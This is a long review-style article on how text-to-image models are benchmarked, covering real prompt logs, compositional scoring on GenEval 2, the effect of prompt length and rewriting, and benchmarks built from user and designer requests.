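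Short prompts can still ask for difficult things. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, analyzed 20,840 prompts from a commercial image platform and sorted the failures into twelve categories, including posters with lettering, charts, screenshots of apps, recent events, and characters from games and films. They also listed 31,537 named people, characters and things from user requests, 93.1% of which occurred in only one prompt, whereas GenEval's prompts use 80 kinds of object.

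Wang and colleagues designed their list to have many rare entries, so 93.1% may overstate how varied ordinary requests are. Their categories describe failures, so they show that people ask for such things but not how often. The paper's average prompt lengths (266 characters in English and 89 in Chinese) don't show how long real requests are, because the researchers generated those prompts from templates and with language models.

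*ImageRSI* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a little more evidence on how common charts and designs are. Its 961 requests are based on hard cases from real use and have checklists averaging 8.5 items. Infographics and design or art requests together make up about a quarter of the test portion, and illustrations and scenes make up the rest. One request is for a desert gas station with a complete Shell emblem, including the word "Shell", on both the canopy and the fuel pump. Because these are deliberately hard cases, the average request on the same platforms probably has fewer requirements.

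What people request may also depend on what models can do. In SAC, images from prompts containing "equations" had an average rating of 2.4 out of 10, the lowest for any common term, compared with 5.5 overall. Xie and colleagues attribute such low ratings to vague wording, but "equations" isn't very vague, and the 2022 model was probably bad at writing them. Few users would have kept asking, so the shortage of posters and diagrams in old logs is weak evidence that people didn't want them.

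The newest public prompts come from arenas, sites where people type a prompt, compare two models' pictures and vote to produce a ranking. One such site, Arena, derived seven categories by grouping its image prompts by similarity, including portraits, 3D images and commercial logos. A prompt can have several tags, which suits real requests better than the single challenge label on each PartiPrompts prompt.

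People who visit an arena may be there partly to test models. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) provides indirect evidence. About 30% of the text prompts it studied from LMArena, as the site used to be called, were about programming and software, and more than 1,000 were just greetings such as "hi there". Image users may differ, but the greetings resemble the "test" and "help" prompts of 2022.

Far more people now ask a general chat assistant for pictures. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a study of 1.5 million conversations on a service with 700 million weekly users. According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), multimedia requests made up about 7% of messages and jumped when new image tools arrived in 2025. If one in a hundred weekly users asked for a picture that week, that would be seven million people, compared with 10,380 in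 DiffusionDB.

The study, the largest known of a chat assistant, doesn't show how long people's prompts were, how many requirements they included or whether they used style words, because nobody on the research team saw the content of users' messages, according to a statement quoted by the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School. There seems to be no public log of image prompts from ChatGPT, Gemini or any other chat assistant.

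People can now upload a photo and ask an image generator to change it, or supply several pictures to combine. *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025) drew on online posts about OpenAI's GPT-4o image generation, and its tasks include text-only requests, edits of one picture and combinations of several. The posts show that people make all three kinds of request, but people presumably share their more striking results, so the mix may not match everyday use.

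Arena logs could show what share of requests involve a user's own pictures, but researchers who want text-to-image prompts remove those requests. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), for example, used prompts that arena users typed between January and March 2026 and filtered out those that needed an input picture. That is reasonable for a text-to-image benchmark, since a request to darken the sky makes no sense without the photo. There seems to be no public figure for this share, either for chat assistants or for professional tools such as Firefly.

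## From single skills to scenes with many elements

Many ordinary requests combine several requirements. Someone who wants a white puppy on the grass beside a blue ball twice its size needs the colors, the size and the setting to be right in the same picture. A model that does well on color, size and position in separate prompts may still fail, partly because each requirement adds another chance of error. The elements can also interfere with one another, as when the model draws a blue puppy and a white ball, a mistake that can't show up when a prompt has only one colored object.

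GenEval allows a small check of whether adding a second object makes the first harder to draw. Its Colors prompts each have one colored object, and its Attribute binding prompts have two. If the second object had no effect, a model's binding score would be about the square of its Colors score. The table compares the two, using the 2023 scores for IF-XL and newer ones from *Mage-Flow* (2026), a report on an efficient image model.

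| Model | Colors | Colors squared | Attribute binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-XL | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

IF-XL got about half the predicted binding score, while Qwen-Image had no shortfall. Interference seems to be real but to vary a lot between models. Some of the shortfall may also come from GenEval's scoring program, which has more chances to make a mistake when a picture has two objects.

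### GenEval 2

Two objects still make a very simple scene. Kamath and colleagues designed GenEval 2 to show how models perform as prompts include more requirements, or atoms. It has 800 prompts, 100 for each number of atoms from three to ten. As in the original GenEval, a program fills in a template. Each prompt has up to three kinds of object, each of which can have a number and an attribute, and a position or a verb can link one object to the next.

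The vocabulary is broader than GenEval's. It has 40 objects, half of them outside COCO, along with 18 colors, patterns and materials, six positions, three verbs ("chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over") and the numbers two to seven. The words "a" and "and" don't count as atoms, so "three pink pigs" has three atoms and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. The program combines words at random, so a prompt can put a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo, but it uses verbs only between animals.

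The instructions for annotators include a worked example: "Three green candles, and six red kangaroos to the right of a green koala." The sample picture has the candles, the kangaroos and the koala, but the kangaroos are the wrong color, in the wrong number and in the wrong place. Six of the nine atoms are correct, so the picture scores 67% at the atom level and zero at the prompt level.

People judged pictures for half the prompts, or 50 pictures per level for each model. The table shows their verdicts as percentages, with and without prompt rewriting by GPT-4o.

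| Model | Atoms right | Atoms right, rewritten | Prompts right | Prompts right, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7 | – | 2.5 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 67.8 | 69.7 | 14.3 | 19.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | 67.0 | 80.4 | 15.3 | 29.5 |
| Bagel | 71.7 | 76.8 | 16.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 85.3 | 26.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 84.4 | 31.0 | 32.3 |

The best model, Qwen-Image with rewriting, got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of prompts. With 400 pictures per model, the margin of error on the prompt score is nearly 5 points, so Qwen-Image's lead over Gemini could be due to chance.

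These scores are far below the ones people gave the same models on the original GenEval, and longer lists of requirements explain only part of the drop. GenEval's prompts have one to four atoms, and people accepted 93.1% of the pictures Gemini made from them without prompt rewriting. GenEval 2's three-atom prompts are hardly longer, yet people accepted only 58% of Gemini's pictures for them. That difference must come mostly from harder requirements, such as counting to seven. The further fall, from 58% at three atoms to 4% at ten, goes with the number of atoms.

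Gemini drew the right objects 99.0% of the time and gave them the right attributes 91.4% of the time. It got verbs right 86.7% of the time, but positions only 70.2% and counts only 70.1%. Qwen-Image was about as good as Gemini at objects and counts but clearly worse at positions (60.2%) and verbs (71.1%).

Some GenEval 2 prompts are already too easy. *CAST* (2026), a paper on a training method for diffusion models, reports that FLUX.2-dev gets an automatic score of at least 0.95 on 150 of the 800 prompts before any extra training, and that a newer version of Qwen-Image does so on 93. Prompts like these add nearly the same amount to every strong model's total, so differences between models look smaller than they are.

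### What independent errors would predict

If a model gets each atom right with probability p, whatever else is in the prompt, it gets a whole prompt of n atoms right with probability pⁿ. GenEval 2 has equal numbers of prompts at each level, so the predicted score for the whole benchmark is

predicted prompt-level score = (p³ + p⁴ + … + p¹⁰) / 8

For Qwen-Image with rewriting, p is 0.853 and the formula gives 38.0%, close to the 35.8% that people found. For Gemini, it gives 35.8%, compared with the observed 31.0%. The table also includes some weaker results.

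| Model | Atoms right | Prompts right, predicted | Prompts right, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Flux.1-dev | 67.0 | 10.9 | 15.3 |
| Bagel | 71.7 | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| Flux.1-dev, rewritten | 80.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 30.5 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 35.8 | 31.0 |
| Qwen-Image, rewritten | 85.3 | 38.0 | 35.8 |

On these totals, most of the gap between 85% and 36% comes from multiplying per-atom accuracy across the atoms in a prompt. A model that gets one atom in seven wrong would fail most of these prompts even if crowded scenes caused no extra errors.

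The totals hide a pattern, though. Here are the predictions for each level, in percent, beside what annotators found without rewriting.

| Atoms | Gemini, predicted | Gemini, observed | Qwen-Image, predicted | Qwen-Image, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 58 | 55 | 58 |
| 4 | 51 | 58 | 45 | 46 |
| 5 | 43 | 42 | 37 | 40 |
| 6 | 36 | 36 | 30 | 34 |
| 7 | 31 | 18 | 25 | 10 |
| 8 | 26 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
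| 9 | 22 | 12 | 17 | 4 |
| 10 | 18 | 4 | 14 | 2 |

Up to six atoms, both models do about as well as they would if their errors on each atom were independent, or slightly better. From seven atoms on they mostly do worse than that, and much worse at ten. Gemini got two of its 50 ten-atom pictures right, while the formula predicts nine. If its errors were independent, a result that low would happen about three times in a thousand. A model with independent errors would succeed on 4% of ten-atom prompts if it got each atom right about 72% of the time, well below Gemini's overall 84.4%.

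The mix of skills does not seem to explain this gap. If a model gets 99% of objects and 70% of counts right, its chance of getting one of each right is 69%, while squaring the average of the two scores gives 71%. This difference can grow in longer prompts, but multiplying the individual skill scores avoids it. "Seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has three objects, three attributes, two counts, a verb and a position. With Gemini's scores, the predicted success rate is 0.990³ × 0.914³ × 0.701² × 0.867 × 0.702, or about 22%, which is even further from the observed 4%.

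Errors also come in clusters, which has the opposite effect and helps to explain why the weak models beat their predictions. If a model leaves out the sheep, it also fails the atoms for the sheep's color and for the flamingos playing with it. That is three failed atoms in one failed picture, so the atom-level score drops more than the prompt-level score. Prompts also differ in difficulty, and a few easy ones can supply most of a weak model's successes. The close match between predicted and observed totals for the strong models may therefore be partly luck, with clustering and interference offsetting each other.

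Kamath and colleagues observed some of the interference directly. Many of the attribute errors they found occurred when a prompt gave different attributes to different objects and the model attached attributes to the wrong objects. The *SANEval* benchmark (2026) separately scores how well models bind colors and shapes to objects, and groups the scores by the number of objects in the prompt. Google's Imagen 3.0 scored 0.59 on color with one object and 0.25 with more than ten. Over the same range, Imagen 4.0 Ultra fell from 0.66 to 0.50, and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 fell from 0.63 to 0.52. On shape, GPT Image 1 fell from 0.41 to 0.10.

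These declines suggest that each object becomes harder to draw correctly as the scene fills up. If a picture earned credit only when every object had the right color, multiplying the odds would take a model from 66% success with one object to about 2% with ten. Imagen 4.0 Ultra scored 0.50, so the metric must give some form of partial credit, and that score would stay level if extra objects did no harm. Seedream 3.0 barely changed until there were more than ten objects, so the number of objects at which scores start to fall seems to differ by model.

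### Length and the number of requirements

The flamingo prompt has twelve words, about the average for DrawBench. GenEval 2 therefore shows that a prompt can be very hard without being long. Benchmarks of long prompts usually increase both the length and the number of requirements, so it is difficult to tell which causes the failures.

DPG-Bench is the best-known example. Hu and colleagues published it with ELLA, a method for connecting a language model to an existing image model. Its 1,065 prompts average 67 words and 21 nouns, compared with nine words and three or four nouns for PartiPrompts. GPT-4 wrote them by taking short prompts from sources such as MS-COCO and PartiPrompts, or a few random object names, and adding details of the scene, the attributes of the objects and the relations between them. People then checked the results. GPT-4 also wrote questions for each prompt, and a VQA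 model, mPLUG-large, answers them for four pictures from each image model. The score is an average over the questions, so it is closer to an atom-level score than a prompt-level one.

In 2024 DPG-Bench separated models well. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 63.2, SDXL 74.7 and DALL-E 3 83.5. The scores in *Mage-Flow* are much closer together, but results on a newer benchmark suggest that this closeness is misleading.

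*Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced T2I-CoReBench, a set of 1,080 prompts averaging 170 tokens. A third of them test composition, which means drawing what the prompt explicitly states. Each of these prompts includes about 25 objects, 20 attributes of one subject, 15 relations or 15 pieces of text, depending on the category. Three language models from different companies wrote them, to avoid favoring any one company's image model. Gemini 2.5 Flash marks each picture against a checklist, and the score is the share of items it finds. The table shows the composition scores beside the DPG-Bench scores from *Mage-Flow*.

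| Model | DPG-Bench | T2I-CoReBench, composition |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 84.2 | 40.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 83.8 | 48.6 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 85.2 | 79.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 88.3 | 78.0 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 87.6 | 84.7 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 87.2 | 89.7 |

Janus-Pro, a small open model, is three points behind Nano Banana Pro on DPG-Bench but 49 points behind on T2I-CoReBench. Lettering explains some of the larger gap, because Janus-Pro can hardly write words in a picture. But it also trails by 26 to 43 points on the prompts about objects, attributes and relations. DPG-Bench alone therefore greatly understates how much worse Janus-Pro is at following long prompts.

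The likely reasons are that DPG-Bench's prompts are less crowded and that its judge is an older VQA model. The added details may also be easy ones. One prompt describes a handbag with a floral pattern on a reflective metal table, next to a sliced avocado, with silverware and a water bottle nearby. A model that puts some tableware beside an avocado has satisfied part of this almost by default. (The judge in T2I-CoReBench comes from the same company as Nano Banana Pro, which is a reason for some caution about that model's first place, though not about a gap of 49 points.)

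Even the models with the best composition scores get few images entirely right. Nano Banana Pro got 91.9% of items right on prompts with about 25 objects. If errors were independent, it would get all 25 right in about 12% of images.

*LongT2IBench*, by Yang, Gu and colleagues, used human annotators to measure the effect of prompt length. It took 3,000 prompts of 30 words or more from real users, GPT-4 and detailed photo captions, and broke each into objects, attributes and relations. Annotators then checked these elements against 14,000 pictures from six models. The share of elements that the pictures got right fell steadily from prompts of 30–50 words to those of more than 110, and relations failed most often. That share should stay level if extra elements do no harm, so the drop is more evidence of interference. It doesn't show whether the words or the elements were responsible, since longer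 prompts had more of both. The failure rate for relations should also be discounted somewhat, because the software automatically ruled out a relation if an annotator marked either of its two objects as wrong.

*TIIF-Bench* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of length by including a short and a long version of each prompt with the same core requirements. One short version is "The birds are more numerous than the fish." In the long version, the birds' feathers catch the light of dawn, and the birds vastly outnumber the fish gliding beneath the rippling water. A VQA model checks each picture by answering yes/no questions about the core requirements.

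Length alone made little difference to the totals. Of the 25 models tested, 20 had scores that changed by two points or less between the short and long prompts. Nano Banana Pro went from 93.1 to 93.3 and Qwen-Image from 87.0 to 87.5. The other five models all scored below 70. Among them, Midjourney v7 lost five points with the long prompts, while Hunyuan-DiT gained about four.

Wei and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more robust to prompt length, and the totals broadly support that. But some totals stay steady only because large changes in individual skills cancel out. Stable Diffusion 3 gained half a point overall with long prompts, yet its lettering score fell from 52 to 28 while its style score rose from 66 to 78. Long prompts probably make it harder for a model to pick out the words that belong in the picture, while giving it more information about a style whose name it doesn't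 recognize. Someone who makes posters would care about the drop in lettering but not about the gain in style.

Prompt length can strongly affect a model trained only on long captions. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the same photographs with different mixtures of long and short captions. The model trained only on long captions scored 0.17 on GenEval. When they pasted each GenEval prompt twelve times in a row, which adds words but no requirements, its score rose to 0.49. When a language model rewrote the prompts instead, it scored 0.73. For the model trained only on short captions, the same repetition lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.34.

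This evidence is unusually clean because the requirements stayed exactly the same. It also means that a low score on short prompts may show only that a model needs long ones to do well. The first model would disappoint a user who typed "a photo of a blue carrot", but it could draw blue carrots reasonably well from a long description.

### Prompt rewriting

Most developers handle this mismatch by training on long captions and having a language model, the rewriter, expand the user's prompt. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open image model, describes the rewriter as a bridge between the user's general intent and the dense description on which diffusion models work best. The rewriter can lengthen a short prompt to match the training captions, add plausible details such as lighting and texture, and spell out what the prompt only implies. If a prompt asks for two backpacks, the rewriter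 can also describe each one separately, so that the image model doesn't have to work from a count.

The effect of prompt rewriting on GenEval 2 scores varied by model. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt in at most 110 words. Rewriting nearly doubled the share of prompts that Flux.1-dev got right, from 15.3% to 29.5%. Qwen-Image gained nine points and Bagel about six. Gemini's gain of 1.3 points is well within the margin of error, and its atom-level score didn't change. A plausible explanation from Li and colleagues is that models like Gemini, which combine language and image generation in a single system, already do much of what a rewriter does.

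The choice of prompt rewriter can matter more than the choice of image model. GenOlympiad is a set of 801 deliberately hard prompts, and its strict score requires an image to meet every demand in the prompt. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when GPT-5.6 Sol, a general language model, rewrote the prompts, but only to 15.1 when PromptEnhancer-32B, a specialized rewriter, did.

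The gains from GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on the skill. On prompts that need some working out, such as 23 dice whose faces add up to 131, the score rose from 6.5 to 55.8. Lettering rose from 30.4 to 62.2, but spatial and three-dimensional problems fell from 18.4 to 12.5. The language model probably solved the arithmetic and gave the image model the faces to draw, but couldn't do the same for perspective, which is hard to put into words.

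T2I-CoReBench also shows that a language model can do the reasoning a prompt requires, while the image model must still draw the result. Two-thirds of its prompts require reasoning, such as inferring that juice should burst out when a fist squeezes a ripe tomato. When OpenAI's o3 rewrote the prompts, Qwen-Image's average score rose from 49.3 to 72.7, while Nano Banana, which already scored 73.6, gained less than five points. Some failures remained after rewriting. One rewritten prompt explicitly described a car with square wheels, but the model still drew round ones.

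Rewriting a prompt can also do harm. Bagel has a mode that reasons about the prompt and rewrites it before generating the image. This mode raised Bagel's reasoning score on T2I-CoReBench from 34.1 to 41.9 but lowered its composition score from 46.4 to 39.6. Li and colleagues think the rewriting may drop details that the prompt stated explicitly. A user who listed twenty objects would be better off with the mode off.

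A rewriter that suits one model may not suit another. *SCOPE* (2026) reports GenEval scores for three image models given prompts from the Z-Image rewriter. Qwen-Image scored 0.76, Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.42 and FLUX.1-dev scored 0.44. Without rewriting, the models scored about 0.81, 0.70 and 0.63 with the GenEval program in the 2025 audit. On prompts for a single object, such as "a photo of a backpack", FLUX.1-dev scored 0.53 in *SCOPE* and 0.98 in *Mage-Flow*. Differences in settings between the papers may explain part of this, but the rewriter seems to have lowered the scores. Even when rewriting helps, the gains can be modest. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) introduces a rewriter trained with feedback from the pictures and reports an improvement of around 2% on DPG-Bench and GenEval, although its main tests were on other prompts.

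### What a score measures after rewriting

When a language model rewrites the prompt, the score measures the language model and the image model together. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which models had to fill in an answer box on a canvas and some of the questions were factual or arithmetical. With their built-in rewriting turned off, two of Alibaba's image models left the box empty every time. With rewriting on, they answered most of the questions. When the researchers deleted the answer from the rewritten prompt, the four open models in the test scored zero on the factual and arithmetical questions, because they had only been copying the rewriter's answers into the picture.

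Someone buying an illustration doesn't need to know whether the image model or the language model did the reasoning, but the distinction matters for comparing scores, because papers differ in whether they use rewriting and in which rewriter they use. The image model also can't always be tested alone. Alibaba's interface lets users switch rewriting off, whereas the language model is always on in Nano-Banana-2.1, GPT-Image-2.5 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image. In the GenOlympiad test of GPT-Image-2.5, the rewriting was therefore a second round on top of whatever OpenAI's own system does, and it still more than doubled the score.

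The most useful scores for a buyer are those produced the way the buyer will use the model. Someone running FLUX.1-dev without a rewriter should expect something like its 15.3% on GenEval 2, or something nearer 29.5% with a good language model rewriting the prompts. Neither figure measures whether the user would like the details the rewriter adds.

Some systems also check and repair their own pictures. *EPIC* reports that FLUX.2-Klein-9B got 79.1% of GenEval 2's atoms and 34.2% of its prompts right with a single attempt per prompt. *EPIC*'s inspect-and-repair loop raised these scores to 90.3% and 71.5%. The eleven-point gain on atoms doubled the share of prompts the model got right, roughly as expected if the chances of getting each atom right multiply. Without prompt rewriting in the loop, the prompt score was 59.7%. The image model was the same throughout, so a reader who saw only "71.5%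 on GenEval 2" could easily credit the model with an improvement that came from the loop.

*Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) describes a system of this kind that makes up to five attempts or edits per prompt and scores 84.3 on GenEval 2. This score is the average of the geometric version of Soft-TIFA, which gives partial credit, so it isn't the percentage of pictures that were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores 44.6 on the same measure, but it had only one attempt per prompt, with no edits.

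## Benchmarks built from user and designer requests

Some benchmark prompts describe images that people are unlikely to request, so several teams have tried to build test prompts from what designers or ordinary users want. Early examples are *GenAI-Bench* (2024) and *OneIG-Bench* (2025). Alibaba published *Qwen-Image-Bench* in May 2026, and Tencent published *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) a month later.

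| Benchmark | Prompts | Who wrote them | Who or what judges alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GenAI-Bench* | 1,600 | Professional designers, sometimes with ChatGPT's help | Three people, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| *OneIG-Bench* | 1,120 in English | Mostly users; a language model then rewrote the prompts | A VQA model |
| *Qwen-Image-Bench* | 1,000 | Two language models; artists then edited the drafts | A program trained on the ratings of art-school graduates |
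| WeGenBench | 4,000, half in Chinese | Tencent's team selected them, partly to match usage data | A VQA model with a checklist, and a program trained on expert reviews |

### How each team made its prompts

Designers who use tools such as Midjourney in their jobs helped to draw up the list of skills for *GenAI-Bench*. They then collected prompts that suited their work, such as "a bookshelf with no books, only picture frames". The researchers asked them to avoid celebrities, copyrighted characters and anything open to interpretation, such as a butterfly that symbolizes renewal. These rules would exclude the DiffusionDB prompt for Berto Romero as Willy Wonka, which includes both a celebrity and a copyrighted character.

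Each prompt has a tag for every skill it tests, about three on average. Roughly half the prompts also test at least one "advanced" skill: counting, comparison, negation, universality ("every chef is preparing a dish") or differentiation (telling similar objects apart).

*OneIG-Bench* draws its prompts from user inputs, public web data and older datasets. The researchers grouped similar prompts, removed near-duplicates and had a language model rewrite the rest to fit a length quota. People took out sensitive or contradictory prompts. About a quarter of the final prompts have fewer than 30 words, half have 30 to 60, and a quarter have more than 60. By contrast, more than half of the prompts in DiffusionDB would count as short.

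Alibaba's team instead started with skills and wrote requests that needed them. For each prompt, a program picked at least three of 56 narrow skills, called facets, such as Quantity, Font or Physical Logic. Two language models drafted a prompt that needed all the chosen skills, and artists discarded weak drafts and rewrote others. A language model then lengthened some of the prompts, so that half are short and half long. Short English prompts have at most 235 characters, about the average length of a Lexica prompt from 2022.

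WeGenBench's prompts come closest to the logs in length. Half of its 4,000 prompts test lettering, and the other half are general prompts. The 1,000 general prompts in English average 30.8 words, with a median of 27, and about 60% of them specify no style. Liang and colleagues based the mix of subjects on usage data, so portraits make up 19.7% of the Chinese prompts. But they also set a minimum number of prompts for each subject and deliberately kept difficult ones, and 57% of the general prompts fall into the top two of five difficulty levels.

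### One prompt scored on several skills

One WeGenBench prompt asks for five mariachi musicians in black and silver suits on a sunlit cobblestone plaza scattered with orange marigold petals. Each musician has a different instrument: a gold trumpet, a white guitar, a violin, a vihuela (a small relative of the guitar) or a guitarrón (a very large one). Liang and colleagues report that even GPT-Image-2 and Seedream 4.5 left out instruments or gave them to the wrong players.

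WeGenBench's checklists have 2 to 20 yes/no questions per prompt. The table shows a possible checklist for the musicians, using WeGenBench's types of question but not its wording.

| Type | What the questions check | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | Musicians, suits, trumpet, guitar, violin, vihuela, guitarrón, petals | 8 |
| Attributes | Exactly five musicians; the colors of the suits, trumpet, guitar and petals | 5 |
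| Relations | A different instrument for each musician; petals on the cobblestones | 2 |
| Scene | A sunlit plaza | 1 |
| Activity | The musicians are playing | 1 |

Each question has a weight, and the prompt's score is

score = (total weight of the questions passed) / (total weight of all questions)

Suppose a picture is right except that two of the musicians hold ordinary guitars instead of the vihuela and the guitarrón. It fails the two questions about those instruments and the one about different instruments. With equal weights, it scores 14/17, or 82%. The benchmark then averages the scores across prompts, so a prompt with twenty questions counts as much as one with two.

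This prompt would presumably have tags for several skills, including exact quantity. Liang and colleagues score a model on each tag by averaging its scores on all prompts with that tag, so the 82% would lower the quantity result even though the picture has exactly five musicians. DrawBench's Counting category has the same flaw, and adding more tags spreads it to more skills. Using the answers to individual questions avoids the problem, because the question about the number of musicians gets a "yes".

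A *GenAI-Bench* rater would give the whole picture one score, perhaps a 4 for "a few minor discrepancies", and that score would count under every skill tagged in the prompt. DALL-E 3's average ratings for the study's five basic skills, from attributes to actions, all lie between 4.2 and 4.4. The model may be equally good at all five, but shared prompts and ratings would push the averages together even if it weren't.

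The VQA model in *OneIG-Bench* also answers separate questions, but some depend on others. If a prompt asks for a white guitar and the image has no guitar, the question about its color scores zero too, so leaving out an object lowers the score more when the prompt describes it in detail.

In *Qwen-Image-Bench*, the judging program would mark each relevant facet as a fail (0 points), a pass (60) or excellent (100). An image of the musicians might get 60 for Quantity, 60 for Color and 0 for Cultural Elements. The program averages the facets within each sub-skill, then the sub-skills within each of five broad areas, then the areas. Readers can use the separate marks to trace a failure, but an average of 60 could mean that every facet passed, or that 60% were excellent and the rest failed.

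### What the results add

GenEval has no prompts with "no" or "without", and *GenAI-Bench* shows why that omission matters. The table gives the average human ratings, out of 5, for the oldest and the best image model in the study.

| Skill | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiation | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Comparison | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Counting | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Universality | 3.2 | 3.8 |
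| Negation | 2.9 | 3.0 |

DALL-E 3 was much better at everything except negation, where it had barely improved. These models are old, but Liang and colleagues found in 2026 that even the best models still had trouble with counting and with instructions not to draw something.

*OneIG-Bench* shows that models with nearly equal alignment scores can differ widely in lettering. Seedream 3.0 and Lumina-Image 2.0 scored 0.818 and 0.819 on alignment but 0.865 and 0.106 on lettering, so only Seedream 3.0 could be used to make posters.

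Nearly every model in that study also followed prompts written in full sentences better than lists of tags or phrases, which many hobbyists use. CogView4, for example, scored 0.796 on sentences and 0.737 on lists. Length had a smaller effect on the best models. GPT-4o's alignment score was 0.869 on short prompts and 0.838 on long ones.

The same study measured how much a model's pictures for one prompt differ from one another, which matters to people who want to explore ideas. GPT-4o had the second-best alignment score but the lowest score for variety, 0.151. Kolors 2.0 reached 0.300 and was only slightly worse at alignment. (A high score for variety is not always good. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the highest, partly because its pictures often strayed from the prompt.)

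Benchmarks with realistic prompts can still saturate. On WeGenBench's checklists, 16 of the 18 model versions tested got at least 90% of the points, and GPT-Image-2 got 97%. The checklists have about 18,000 questions, or about nine for each general prompt, so a model that passes each question 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get about 76% of prompts completely right (0.97⁹). The separate program trained on expert reviews, which scores the whole picture out of 10, spread the models further apart, from 6.11 to 8.95.

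Two of these benchmarks rank GPT Image 2 and GLM Image in opposite order for lettering. On the Chinese prompts in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, GPT Image 2 scored 78.8 for accurate text, while GLM Image, the weakest model overall, scored 56.8. In WeGenBench, GLM Image scored 0.78 and GPT Image 2 scored 0.56. WeGenBench's score combines the share of requested characters that appear in the picture with the share of characters in the picture that were requested. The two models were close on the first share, at 88% for GLM Image and 85% for GPT Image 2. But only 52% of the characters in GPT Image 2's pictures were requested, compared with 75% for GLM Image.

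Liang and colleagues attribute the extra characters to built-in prompt rewriting, which adds unrequested text. In their tests, ERNIE-Image-Turbo scored 0.65 with rewriting and 0.75 without it. Whether the extra text is an error depends on the job. A café owner who wants a sign that says "Open" would mind invented opening hours, but an illustrator drawing a busy street might welcome additional shop signs.

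Artists also look for faults that a list of requested objects misses, such as deformed hands. On *Qwen-Image-Bench*'s Chinese prompts, GPT Image 2 had the best score for Anatomical Fidelity, at 20.9. A passing picture gets at least 60 points, so at most 35% of its pictures can have passed. Yet senior reviewers rated the same model 9.19 out of 10 for aesthetics, the area that includes anatomy. The scoring program probably fails pictures for faults that experts consider minor. The researchers mainly checked whether it ranks models in the same order as experts do. The rankings agree closely (a rank correlation of 0.92), but this doesn't show that the program judges individual pictures correctly.

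### How realistic the prompts are

Filtering removes much of what makes real prompts awkward. GenAI-Bench leaves out celebrities and fictional characters, though they are common subjects. It doesn't test style either, although heavy users' prompts are full of style words. Vague requests such as "an app icon for hiking" are hard to score, so checklist designers have a reason to drop them.

Rewriting by language models or experts changes the requests that remain. OneIG-Bench's prompts may keep users' subjects, but a program partly determines their length and wording. Alibaba's artists can usefully judge whether a prompt resembles a job a client might pay for, but the prompts they judged started from a list of 56 facets. A client's brief normally starts from a purpose and may need only one or two of those facets.

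Usage data is a better starting point for a benchmark, but selecting for difficulty distorts the mix of requests. Negation appears in 20.3% of WeGenBench's general English prompts. Liang and colleagues link this to English speakers' brief, factual prompts, but it seems more likely that selecting for difficulty made negation common, because models handle it poorly.

Users also run into refusals, which barely affect the scores. GPT-Image-2 returned no picture for 39 of WeGenBench's 2,000 general prompts, and Liang and colleagues attribute such gaps to safety filters and copyright restrictions. They excluded these prompts from the averages to avoid penalizing models for their safety policies. This is fair to the models, but the averages don't reflect how often users would get no picture.

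A company that builds image models may also favor its own models when it designs a test. Alibaba makes Qwen Image, and the judging program for *Qwen-Image-Bench* is built on an Alibaba language model. The evidence of favoritism in the scoring is weak, since Qwen Image 2.0 Pro came fifth of 18 and the senior reviewers, who rated the pictures separately, also ranked it fifth.

The choice of facets gives a company more room to influence the results. Alibaba's model beat the average of the models ranked second to fourth by 11.4 points on accurate text and by 10.2 on storyboards, and it would probably have looked less strong on a benchmark without these facets. In Tencent's benchmark, a version of Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 had the best alignment scores among the open models, clearly ahead of Qwen-Image-2512. In Alibaba's benchmark, Qwen-Image-2512 was slightly ahead of HunyuanImage 3.0 overall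 on Chinese prompts and level with it on English ones. The two teams tested different versions of the Tencent model, so the difference may not be due to bias, but a buyer comparing these two models shouldn't rely on either company's ranking alone.

The judging program also misses some gaps that experts see. The senior reviewers gave 8.63 out of 10 to Nano Banana Pro and 7.43 to GPT Image 1.5. On the same Chinese prompts, the program gave them 59.5 and 59.7 out of 100. This may be partly because all 18 models score close to 60 on fairness and safety, so those facets add nearly the same amount to every total.

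### Prompts that change over time

All four sets use fixed lists of prompts, which developers can train on once they are public. *DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) continuously generates new prompts to prevent this. It starts from 14,845 photo descriptions in DOCCI, the collection Google used to test Imagen 3, and splits each into parts such as subject, lighting and setting. A program combines parts from different descriptions, and a language model turns the combination into a prompt with a checklist. About a trillion combinations are possible, so memorizing prompts does not help.

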